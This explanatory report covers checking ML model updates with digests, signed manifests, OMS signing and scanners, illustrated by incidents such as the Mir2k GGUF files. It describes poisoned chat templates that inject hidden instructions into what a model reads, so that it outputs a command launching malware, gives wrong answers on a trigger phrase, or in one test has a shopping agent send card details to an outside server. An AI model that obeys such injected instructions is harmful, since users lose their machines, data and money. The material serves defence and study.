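# Checking machine learning model updates before deployment and recording model changes

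## What a model update contains and what checks on it can show

Training a machine learning model produces a large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A computer needs several other files to run the model, and together with the weights they make up a model package. A model update is any change to what an operator serves to its users, whether to the weights, the model's standing instructions, the settings or the serving software. Before an update goes live, the operator has to confirm that the new files are intact, come from the right party and are the intended version, and that the updated model behaves acceptably. The operator then keeps a change record of what changed and when, who made and approved the change, and which checks it passed.

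The organisation that trains a model is often not the one that runs it. Google's April 2025 announcement of a software library for signing models described three usual stages: one team trains a large general model, another adjusts it to a particular task, and the model then goes into an application. Different companies may handle these stages, and they pass the model along through model hubs, which are online repositories that anyone can download from. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The files can change at every hand-over without the next team noticing.

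### The parts of a model package

| Part | Purpose | Code or instructions it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Depends on the file format: some formats can run code on loading, others hold only numbers |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and settings | Normally data, but it can direct the loading software to outside files or code |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into units and numbers them | Normally data, but some packages supply it as Python code |
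| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | A small program, which can also insert instructions |
| Custom code | Defines components that the standard software lacks | Python code that runs when the user loads the model |

Opening a file of model weights can start an attacker's program if the file is in pickle format, the Python language's own format for saving objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python executes to rebuild the saved object, and that these instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs a command on the machine. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weight values. Pickle was still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at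 least 1,000 downloads a month.

Safer loading software helps but has limits. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has a loader that refuses any function outside a short approved list, but in a sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained a model that this loader could not open. A data-only format also does not guarantee safety when the file describes a whole model and not just its weights. In *When Secure Isn't*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined frameworks that advertise secure loading of complete models and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code through a crafted model.

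Some packages openly include code. A settings file cannot describe a new kind of layer to standard software, so the package has to supply the Python code that defines it. Siddiq and colleagues counted 36,697 repositories on Hugging Face that include such code, 1.74% of the total. To run it, the user has to turn on the `trust_remote_code` option, which gives the code the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. A configuration file can lead to a similar result less visibly. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes an entry, meant for fetching remote files, that an attacker can edit to point to a malicious repository.

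A language model reads one continuous text, which the chat template assembles from the conversation, marking which words come from the user and which from the operator. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that most templates are programs in a language called Jinja2 and run every time the model answers. They studied templates inside GGUF files, which pack weights, tokenizer and template together. Publishers use GGUF mostly for quantised models, copies whose weights take fewer bits so that they run on smaller machines. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) had suggested GGUF as a format that holds extra information but no executable code, which is right only in the narrow sense that a template cannot start programs on the machine if the serving software isolates it properly. The template can still add sentences to what the model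 reads, and the model will tend to obey them.

Much of what shapes a model's answers lies outside the update package. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, is usually a separate text. The model also depends on libraries and hardware drivers. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current verification stops at the model files, although a compromised library can also affect the model.

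### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the United States standards institute NIST, defines several such functions. For a secure function, nobody can feasibly find a file that fits a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. NIST adds that any change to the file will very probably produce a different digest.

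Take a toy package of two files. The file `weights.bin` contains only the letters "abc", and `config.txt` contains only the word "hello". SHA-256, one of the functions in the standard, gives each file a digest of 256 bits, which programmers write as 64 characters. *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* lists the value for "abc" and *SHA-256 Hashing Explained* the one for "hello". Shortened in the middle, they form this manifest, a list of the files with the digest of each:

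```
weights.bin   ba7816bf...f20015ad
config.txt    2cf24dba...938b9824
```

If one bit of `config.txt` flips, "hello" can become "Hello", because in the usual encoding a lowercase letter and its capital differ by one bit. The digest then becomes `185f8db3...26381969`, which has no visible relation to the old one. Anyone who recomputes the digest and compares it with the manifest will see that the file has changed, but not where the change is or whether it matters. With real weights, one wrong bit might have no noticeable effect or might ruin the output, and the mismatch looks the same in both cases.

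The manifest alone protects only against accidental changes, because an attacker who can alter `config.txt` on a server can probably also alter the manifest next to it and write in the new digest. The publisher therefore signs the manifest, using a private key to compute a value called a signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the attacker rewrites the manifest, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't make a new one in the publisher's name without the private key.

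*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a single manifest that lists the digest of every file in the package. The Open Source Security Foundation's signature format follows the same pattern. Signing each file separately would leave the recipient with many signatures to collect and check, and the files could become inconsistent with one another. With a signed manifest, the recipient validates the signature, then recomputes the digest of every file on disk and compares each one with the manifest. If any file doesn't match, the whole package fails. Users who need only some of the files can check just those, and a digest of the entire list can identify the exact package.

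A model's provenance is the account of which data, code and earlier models went into it, and by what steps. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact's provenance or any other property. For the toy package, a laboratory might sign a statement that the package with this digest came out of a particular training script or scored 91% on a particular test. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, stress that such a claim must include the artifact's digest, because otherwise someone could attach a good test result to a different model. The statement may still be false. The signature ties it to whoever made it, so a recipient who discovers the falsehood can stop trusting that party, but the scheme offers little other remedy.

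### Four questions for a check

With these tools an operator can ask four things about an update:

1. Are these the published bytes?
2. Who vouches for them?
3. Is this the version meant to run?
4. Does it behave as expected?

Digests show whether a model's files contain the right bytes, provided the operator got the expected digests from somewhere an attacker could not alter. Files can change after the download, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to verify them on arrival and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory.

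To know who vouches for a package, the operator needs a signature and must decide beforehand whose signatures to accept. The signature protects only what the manifest covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while templates and descriptive files can still be changed. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack that the paper tested. Liu and Tsai (2026) emphasise in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature on the original weights does not establish that somebody else's quantised copy is faithful to them.

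An outdated version can still have a valid signature, so the operator has to record the exact version it approved and refuse to load any other. Engineers call the approved version a pinned revision and identify it by a digest or by a commit, the identifier of one saved state of a repository. If the operator asks a hub for "the latest" instead, whoever controls the repository at the time chooses which version it gets.

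Comparing bytes or keys cannot show how an update behaves, including what the package does to the machine. Most scanners search the files for functions known to be dangerous, and attackers evade them by using less familiar functions with the same effect. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, instead ran the models and recorded their requests to the operating system. Among 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026, they found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of these. The true rates may be lower, because the count excludes any malicious models missed by Ali and Case's own system, which cannot detect a payload that stays inactive during the run.

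The other part concerns the model's answers, which the operator has to test, and tests can only sample the possible inputs. The Coalition for Secure AI concedes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Tan and colleagues consider the hard case to be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present and that integrity checks alone cannot rule out.

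### How an update goes wrong

A file may not match the original because a disk error or interrupted download damaged it, or because someone tampered with it in storage or transit. Siddiq and colleagues describe tampering through compromised mirror sites and proxies, and through altered caches. Model-loading software keeps a local copy of what it downloads, so an attacker who changes that copy can make harmful code run later without altering the original repository.

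In a substitution, the files are undamaged but belong to the wrong package. An attacker might copy a well-known model, add harmful code and publish the result as an improved version. Or the attacker might hijack a trusted publisher's account and upload the altered model under the publisher's name. A signature then helps only if the attacker did not also get the signing key. A rollback attack delivers an old, validly signed version to bring back flaws the publisher has since fixed.

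An insider may also change a model without approval, for example between the end of training and publication. If the publisher signs the model only at publication, the signature will cover the altered files. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants models signed as early as possible and again at release. Even a change with every proper approval can do harm, either because nobody noticed a fault or because the publisher intended the harm.

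The table takes each question alone and shows whether it would catch the fault.

| Fault | Published bytes? | Who vouches? | Version meant to run? | Expected behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | Yes | No | No | If the damage shows in tests |
| Tampering in storage or transit | Yes, if the manifest is intact | If the attacker rewrote the manifest | If the attacker rewrote a pinned manifest | If tests reach the altered part |
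| Substitution | No, if the package has its own matching manifest | Yes, unless the attacker has the publisher's key | Yes, if the operator pinned a digest | If tests reach the altered part |
| Rollback | No | No | Yes | If tests cover the old flaw |
| Unauthorised change by an insider | If it came after signing | If the insider cannot use the signing key | If it came after approval of an exact digest | If tests reach the altered part |
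| Authorised change that is faulty or malicious | No | No, though it identifies the signer | No | If tests reach the fault |

If a bad change is authorised, the operator has only tests to catch it. The insider row also understates the risk, because it covers only changes to the package. Someone who edits the system prompt alters none of the signed files, so the operator will catch the edit only if the prompt goes through the same checks.

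Tan and colleagues propose combining the checks at one gate, which allows a package, blocks it, or quarantines it when evidence is missing. The gate writes a record that people can audit in every case. They have published a design and an evaluation plan, but no measurements yet.

### What a change record is for

Records matter most when a check has missed something. Suppose an operator replaces the weights on Monday and the chat template on Tuesday, and complaints arrive on Wednesday. If the record lists both changes with their digests, engineers can run the old and new parts in different combinations to find which change caused the fault. If it lists only the weights, they will probably look there first, even if the template is at fault. The Coalition for Secure AI describes auditors tracing problems further back, using a biased model's signed claims to find the data source or processing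 step responsible, as far as such claims exist.

A record also shows who is responsible for a change. A signature identifies a key or an account, but the operator may need to know who proposed the change, who approved it and on what test results. Security standards require records to include some of this information. An insider with access to the record could remove the evidence, so the record also needs protection. One method is a transparency log, a public record built so that others can detect any deleted or altered entry.

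To return to a good version, the operator needs that version's digest and a stored copy of its files, since nobody can rebuild a file from its digest. Restoring an old version on purpose looks the same at the file level as a rollback attack, so the operator has to approve the old version again and record it as the one meant to run. Otherwise, a working version check will reject it.

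## A model made harmful by a later update: the Mir2k files on Hugging Face, November 2026

In November 2026 a new account called Mir2k published two language models on Hugging Face as GGUF files. It advertised them as "uncensored", meaning that they would answer requests that the original models refuse. A few days later it changed them so that every reply began with a command that would start a Windows program hidden in the model file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains how the attack worked.

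### How the attack unfolded

Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected other developers to release, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Mir2k uploaded one working model that day and another on 24 November. Each file had an 11.47 MB program after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The chat templates were harmless at this stage, so the models behaved normally and the program did nothing.

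On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new template added a message, invisible in the chat window, that told the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied that command into the Windows command shell, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. Loading the model or chatting with it was not enough to start the program. The first version of the command looked for the model file in one fixed place, and the second searched more widely.

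Once running, the program gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency when the machine was idle. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that people who had downloaded the models before 26 November had the program on their disks but not the template that prompted them to run it. Mir2k used an ordinary account and its own files, without breaking into the hub as other attackers had in July 2026.

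### What the scan counted

Düzgün found the models by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these repositories contained GGUF files. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious models, two from Mir2k and three from an account called timdedid.

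The timdedid models were identical copies of one small model, and their template targeted AI agents, models that can operate a computer. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody but the attackers knows what it did.

By 27 November the hub had counted 2,428 downloads, of which 1,946 were of the Mir2k models. Düzgün's headline calls these downloads victims, although the article says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The article treats the figure as an upper limit on the number of affected users, but that limit isn't firm, because one person can copy a downloaded file to many machines and Faisal reported that the count had reached 2,807 a day later. No source gives the number of infected computers, which may still be much smaller than the download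 count because someone had to run the command or let an agent run it.

The total of five also depends on what the scan looked for. *Canary*, an undated audit of GGUF templates on the same hub, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models. The two projects may have scanned at different times or defined "malicious" differently. If Düzgün had scanned on 25 November and checked only the templates, both Mir2k models would have passed.

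Reports differ on whether the models are still available, mainly because they describe different days. Düzgün listed all five as online on 27 November. Faisal wrote the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick confirmed this through Hugging Face's API on 29 November. One timdedid model was still available that day from Ollama, another service that distributes models, and the model's page there showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it without downloading it, by matching the SHA-256 digest in Ollama's manifest to that of the malicious file.

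### Why some formats can hide or run a program

A GGUF file starts with a header and descriptive data, including the chat template. A table then lists the position and size of each tensor (a block of weights), and the weights follow. The loading software reads weights only from the listed positions. If the last tensor ends at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file is 5,011,470,000 bytes long, the software will load the model without reading the final 11.47 MB and will give no warning.

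The safetensors loader checks that the listed tensors fill the file exactly and rejects any file with bytes left over, so an attacker can't append a program to a safetensors file without making the model unusable. Models in this format still have chat templates, usually in a separate file, and an attacker could poison those in the same way.

Pickle files are more dangerous because Python runs the instructions they contain when it loads them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the risky instructions into those that import a function by name, those that call it with values stored in the file, and those that alter existing objects. Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild the model's layers, but attackers can use them to run their own commands.

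Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Kellas and colleagues found a much higher share in 2025, but their sample included older repositories, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how fast pickle is disappearing.

### How scanners work and what they miss

Most pickle scanners read the file without running it. Scanners that use a list of forbidden functions let unfamiliar ones through, while those that use a list of permitted functions wrongly flag harmless models that need something unusual. In a test by Qin and colleagues, Fickling, which has a very short permitted list, flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it could scan. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list and wrongly flagged 177 of 697.

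Ali and Case also used a published collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files to compare several scanners with ModelShield, their own system, which runs the models.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 2 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 37 | 0 |

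Most of ModelShield's 37 misses were harmless. In 23 of them, the supposed attack ran but only did something like print a message, and one file contained no attack. Another nine needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked. These nine show a real weakness of testing models by running them, because an attack may work only on the victim's kind of machine.

Attackers can also exploit differences between the scanner and the software that loads the model. If they pack a pickle file inside a type of archive that the loader opens but the scanner does not, the scanner never reaches the harmful instructions. Qin and colleagues tried seven such files on ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none of the scanners could scan any of them. They also built two files that reach a dangerous function without naming it where a scanner would look. ModelScan scanned both and reported nothing.

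The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, uses the framework's normal loading procedure to find the instructions and works through them without executing the dangerous ones. A language model then judges whether each suspicious function serves to rebuild the model. DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in the test set and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The test set includes the attacks that the researchers designed DITTO to catch, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it would detect attacks that nobody has described yet.

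A hub's safety label can miss a malicious file or flag a harmless one. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the site labelled two malicious files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. Even a correct warning does not necessarily block a download. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) described a pickle model that collected data from the machine and contacted outside servers. It was still publicly accessible after the hub had flagged it.

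These tools offered little protection against Mir2k. A GGUF file has no pickle instructions to examine, and antivirus programs raised no alert on the live files in Düzgün's tests. Mir2k had compressed one copy of the program, which defeats scanners that search for familiar patterns, and put filler after the other, which defeats scanners that read only the end of a file. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's antivirus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger than that even when quantised. Running the models in isolation would probably not have exposed the attack either, because the harm began only when a person ran the command.

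### Poisoned chat templates

Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, described malicious instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues later tested how well the method works on 18 models. They added fewer than ten lines to each model's template and left the weights unchanged. The added lines did nothing until a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, then inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

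Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the phrase. The models answered 90% correctly on average with the original template and no phrase. The altered template or the phrase alone made almost no difference, but together they reduced accuracy to 15%. In a separate test, a shopping agent with a poisoned template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached the payment page. The purchases still went through normally.

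Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its scanners flagged none of them. The scanners look for code that attacks the computer, but the template uses ordinary commands for assembling text. The security company JFrog says newer versions of llama-cpp-python, a popular GGUF library, prevent templates from running programs, but Mir2k's template only had to add text.

Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template with the one in the original developer's repository. They warn that this would also flag the many templates that people have changed for good reasons, and that an attacker can disguise added lines so that an automatic search for suspicious patterns misses them. Checking templates may still be manageable, since they counted only 3,130 different ones among about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A hub could have people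 review the common templates and look closely at any new one.

### Counterfeit models

Other attackers that autumn relied on Python code in the package. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 repositories that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. The attackers wanted servers with powerful graphics processors. The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner if the user had turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. The hub's scanners did not detect the script. Hugging Face removed the first accounts, but the attackers returned within days with 19 more repositories.

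ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a smaller campaign that JFrog discovered on 24 November. An AI agent, directed by an unidentified person, published a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed the loading software to Python code that stole passwords and keys. The agent published its own keys by testing the model on its own machine. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second fake model, this time without weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

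In both campaigns the package was harmful from the first upload. Anyone who read its Python files before turning on `trust_remote_code` could have avoided it, and the missing weights would have been a strong hint. A user who reviewed only the template of a Mir2k model on 24 November would have found nothing wrong and would have needed to look again two days later to find the harmful change.

### What would have stopped the update

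Pinning a revision would have kept the new template from anyone who had approved an earlier version, while a server that fetched the latest files at each start would have installed it automatically. But pinning does not make the approved version safe. The 24 November version already included the hidden program, and a user who first downloaded the model on 27 November would have pinned the version that prompted people to run that program. A signature would not have helped, because Mir2k could have signed every version of its own files.

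A user who does want to update can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. If the package keeps its parts in separate files, comparing their digests will show that the template has changed and the weights have not. A GGUF file holds all the parts under a single digest, so the user has to extract the template, the settings and each tensor and compare them separately. This would have shown that Mir2k's update had a new template with an instruction to print a command, which would be hard to justify in any update. The comparison would not have revealed the hidden program, because it was in both versions.

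The user could find the program only by examining everything in the file apart from the weights, including any bytes after the last tensor. That check would have worked on the day of the first upload. Düzgün published a free tool, gguf-radar, which looks for such bytes and for suspicious templates and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. Pillar Security found that an attacker can make the hub's web page display a harmless template, so the user should read the one in the downloaded file.

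Operators can also keep a template they have reviewed in a separate file and configure the serving software to use it instead of the one in the package, as ThreatRoundup recommends. The model would then have run without Mir2k's instruction even after the update. None of these practices would detect a backdoor trained into the weights.

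## Signing a model's files: the OpenSSF format and NVIDIA's catalogue

Signing a model's files helps protect users against an attacker who alters the files of a publisher they already trust. It would not have stopped Mir2k, which could have signed its own harmful files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer described it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

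A free program called `model-signing` creates and checks the signatures. OpenSSF released version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The program's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labelled the October release as alpha software. Sigstore, an open-source project, makes signing tools and runs a service that OMS can use instead of long-term keys.

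### How OMS signs and checks a model

The program signs a model in five steps:

1. It computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, apart from Git's own housekeeping files. It can split a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest and puts the list into a fixed form, so that the same files always produce the same text.
3. It writes the manifest as a statement in the in-toto format, which software developers also use for other claims about their products.
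4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an "envelope".
5. It adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one file, the bundle, beside the model.

For the toy package of two files, which contain "abc" and "hello", the bundle would look roughly like this:

```
model.sig (the bundle)
  material for checking:  a certificate or public key
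  envelope
    signature:            a value made with the private key
    statement
      weights.bin         ba7816bf...f20015ad
      config.txt          2cf24dba...938b9824
```

According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the signature has its own file because storing it inside the model would mean changing every model format, and new formats keep appearing. A separate file works with all of them and leaves the model unchanged.

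To verify a model, the program checks the signature and the signer, then builds a new manifest from the files on disk and compares it with the signed one.

### Where the key comes from

OMS supports three ways of signing, and each requires the verifier to know something in advance.

| Method | What the signer uses | What the verifier must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | A private key that the signer keeps | The signer's public key |
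| Certificate chain | A private key and a certificate, in which an authority confirms whose key it is | The certificate of an authority the verifier trusts |
| Sigstore | A login, or the identity of an automated process | The exact identity and the service that confirmed it |

Signing with a bare key pair is the simplest method, but the verifier has to get the public key by a route an attacker does not control. Certificates make this easier because a verifier who trusts one authority can accept many keys that the authority has confirmed. A publisher can also issue a certificate to itself, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this.

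With Sigstore, the signer doesn't have to manage a long-term key. A developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training process presents its own identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate stays valid only long enough to sign one model. The signing program also records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model years later.

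The verifier must name the identity it expects. Anyone with a Google account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a verifier that accepted any valid certificate would also accept files that attackers had signed under their own names. This is why `model-signing` has no default setting for verification, although it has one for signing.

### One check that passes and three that fail

Suppose a laboratory signs the toy package through Sigstore as `release@lab.example`, using a Google login. A user downloads the two files and the bundle, and tells the program to expect that address and login service. The package passes because the signature is valid, the certificate contains the expected address and both digests match.

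If someone changes "hello" in `config.txt` to "Hello", the signature in the bundle is still valid, but the check fails because the file's digest no longer matches the signed manifest.

If the attacker leaves both files alone and adds a third, `helper.py`, every digest in the signed manifest still matches. The check fails only because the program also looks for files that the manifest does not list. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore unlisted files. A user who keeps notes in the model folder might turn it on, and the check would then miss `helper.py`. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite language models, requires users to make sure first that they have not added, removed or changed any file.

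In the last case, the attacker alters the weights, builds a new manifest and signs it as `release@1ab.example`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The signature is valid and every digest matches, but the check fails because the user told the program to expect a different address. If the user had copied the address from the attacker's download page, the package would have passed.

### Who signs and who checks

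Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue of models and software. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer such signatures. NVIDIA signs each version just before publication, and the catalogue marks it with a "Signed" badge. This does not cover everything in the catalogue, since other companies also supply content, according to NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide*. The signed models include Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A successful check of its signature confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that they match Meta's originals.

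Customers have to check the signatures themselves. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. The customer looks up the exact model version NIM uses, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs `model-signing`.

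This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the customer checks a freshly downloaded copy of the model, which does not directly verify the copy that NIM is running. Second, the certificate comes from NGC's own web address, so an attacker who took control of NGC might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer who then downloaded all three would see nothing wrong. Comparing the certificate with a copy saved earlier would reveal the replacement.

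Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the site signed each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account. It then verified the signature and displayed the result, and users could repeat the check themselves. Authors did not have to learn anything new, but anyone who took over an account could upload a model and receive a valid signature in the owner's name. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle signs models routinely.

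IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore as `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and describes the feature as experimental. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* extends OMS beyond models to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. In all these cases, the publisher or hub has automated the signing but leaves the final check before use to the user.

### Why servers still load unchecked models

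Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts programs across a group of machines. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes. Kliukovkin found that publishers had begun to sign models, but that enforcement when servers download models "remains manual".

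When demand rises, KServe starts another copy of the server, and a helper program downloads the model's weights from a storage address. Kubernetes can apply security rules before the server starts, but the weights have not been downloaded by then, so those rules cannot check them. If somebody has replaced the files in storage, the new server will load the replacements and use them to answer users.

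Kliukovkin writes code for KServe and has proposed a remedy, so he has a stake in the problem. But Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* supports his account, acknowledging that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user. It introduces an add-on that verifies a model before the serving program starts and blocks the program if the check fails. The add-on covers only programs that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a team that forgets the label gets no check and no warning. Sigstore described it as an early version under rapid development. Kliukovkin adds that it works on files already in place and does not account for KServe's own downloads.

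Kliukovkin proposes verifying the files inside the download helper. In strict mode, the server starts only if the check succeeds. A crash in the checking program counts as a failure, and so does a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature file. The attacker can then keep new servers from starting by damaging the files, which Kliukovkin accepts as better than serving altered weights. A milder mode reports the problem but starts the server anyway, and he recommends it only for a limited period while a company is switching over.

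The proposal would leave some gaps, because the helper checks the files only once. Another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards, and if only the serving program restarts, it reloads the files without a new check. A rule that accepts anything from a trusted signer would also accept the signer's outdated models, so the proposal also lets operators specify the expected model and version. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design when Kliukovkin published the study.

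Operators can avoid part of the problem by packaging the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for ordinary software. Kubernetes can then refer to the model by its digest, and existing tools can verify it before the server starts, though they need special configuration for models. Most KServe users still keep their models as loose files in online storage.

### What checking costs

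OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub, when a team selects it for an application and each time somebody uses it. A user who follows this advice has to hash the model repeatedly, rather than once as its publisher does.

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) timed a small Python library that stores a model's SHA-256 digest and checks it before opening the file. A 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds, and the speed stayed near 310 MiB per second for files of 10 MiB or more. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take roughly 50 minutes. This estimate extrapolates from files about a thousandth of that size, which the computer had already read into memory before timing began.

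With a large model, the disk may be slower than the hashing. Kliukovkin compared a plain download with two ways of adding SHA-256.

| Model size | Download only | Hashing during the download | Hashing after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download took no measurable extra time, because the processor hashed data faster than it arrived. Hashing the 140 GB model afterwards added 53% to the time, because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again. This second read ran at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit. At that speed, a separate check of one terabyte would take more than two hours. Kliukovkin did not measure how long checking the signature itself takes, but that time does not grow with the size of the model.

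A company can therefore check each download with almost no added delay by building the check into the download. This does not protect a copy that stays on the server's disk for weeks. To detect later changes to that copy, the server has to hash the files again when it loads them, which adds a delay that depends on the speed of the disk and the processor.

### Moving the check to the GPU

Large models usually run on GPUs, processors that perform thousands of calculations at once. Some systems copy weights from disk to GPU memory without passing them through the main processor (the CPU), so the CPU can't hash them as they load. Two systems from October 2025 hash the weights on the GPU instead.

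*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) changes how the digest is built so that a GPU can compute it in parallel. SHA-256 normally processes a file in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU cannot divide the work among its cores. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks at the same time. It then combines the digests in pairs, repeatedly, until one remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. Sentry can also use lattice hashing, which adds the block digests together. Addition gives the same total in any order, so Sentry includes each block's position in its digest so that an attacker cannot rearrange the blocks undetected.

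With the SHA-3 hash function, Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as the usual method on a CPU for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. With SHA-256, an older hash function that modern CPUs speed up with dedicated instructions, Sentry on the same GPU was 1.1 to 30 times as fast, depending on the model and how Sentry arranged the work. The fastest arrangement hashed the weights in place and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model.

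Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model it was tested on, GPT2-XL, is far smaller than today's large models. Its digests also differ from those of the files on disk, so the publisher has to sign with Sentry as well. Because Sentry checks the weights in GPU memory, it would not detect a changed chat template. If the weights came from a pickle file, any harmful instructions in it would have run before Sentry's check. Modelstamp checks the file before opening it. It also checks whether the versions of important software libraries match those the developer used when saving the model, which a digest of the model can't show.

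*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, focuses on tampering between a model's verification and its use. If the CPU verifies a model and then sends it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine could alter the weights on the way. The Intel design instead hashes the weights on the GPU that will run the model. It uses a Merkle tree, so after a small update it hashes only the changed parts. It processes models larger than the GPU's memory in pieces. Eventually the hardware would attest to the result, but this depends on Intel features that were not yet available.

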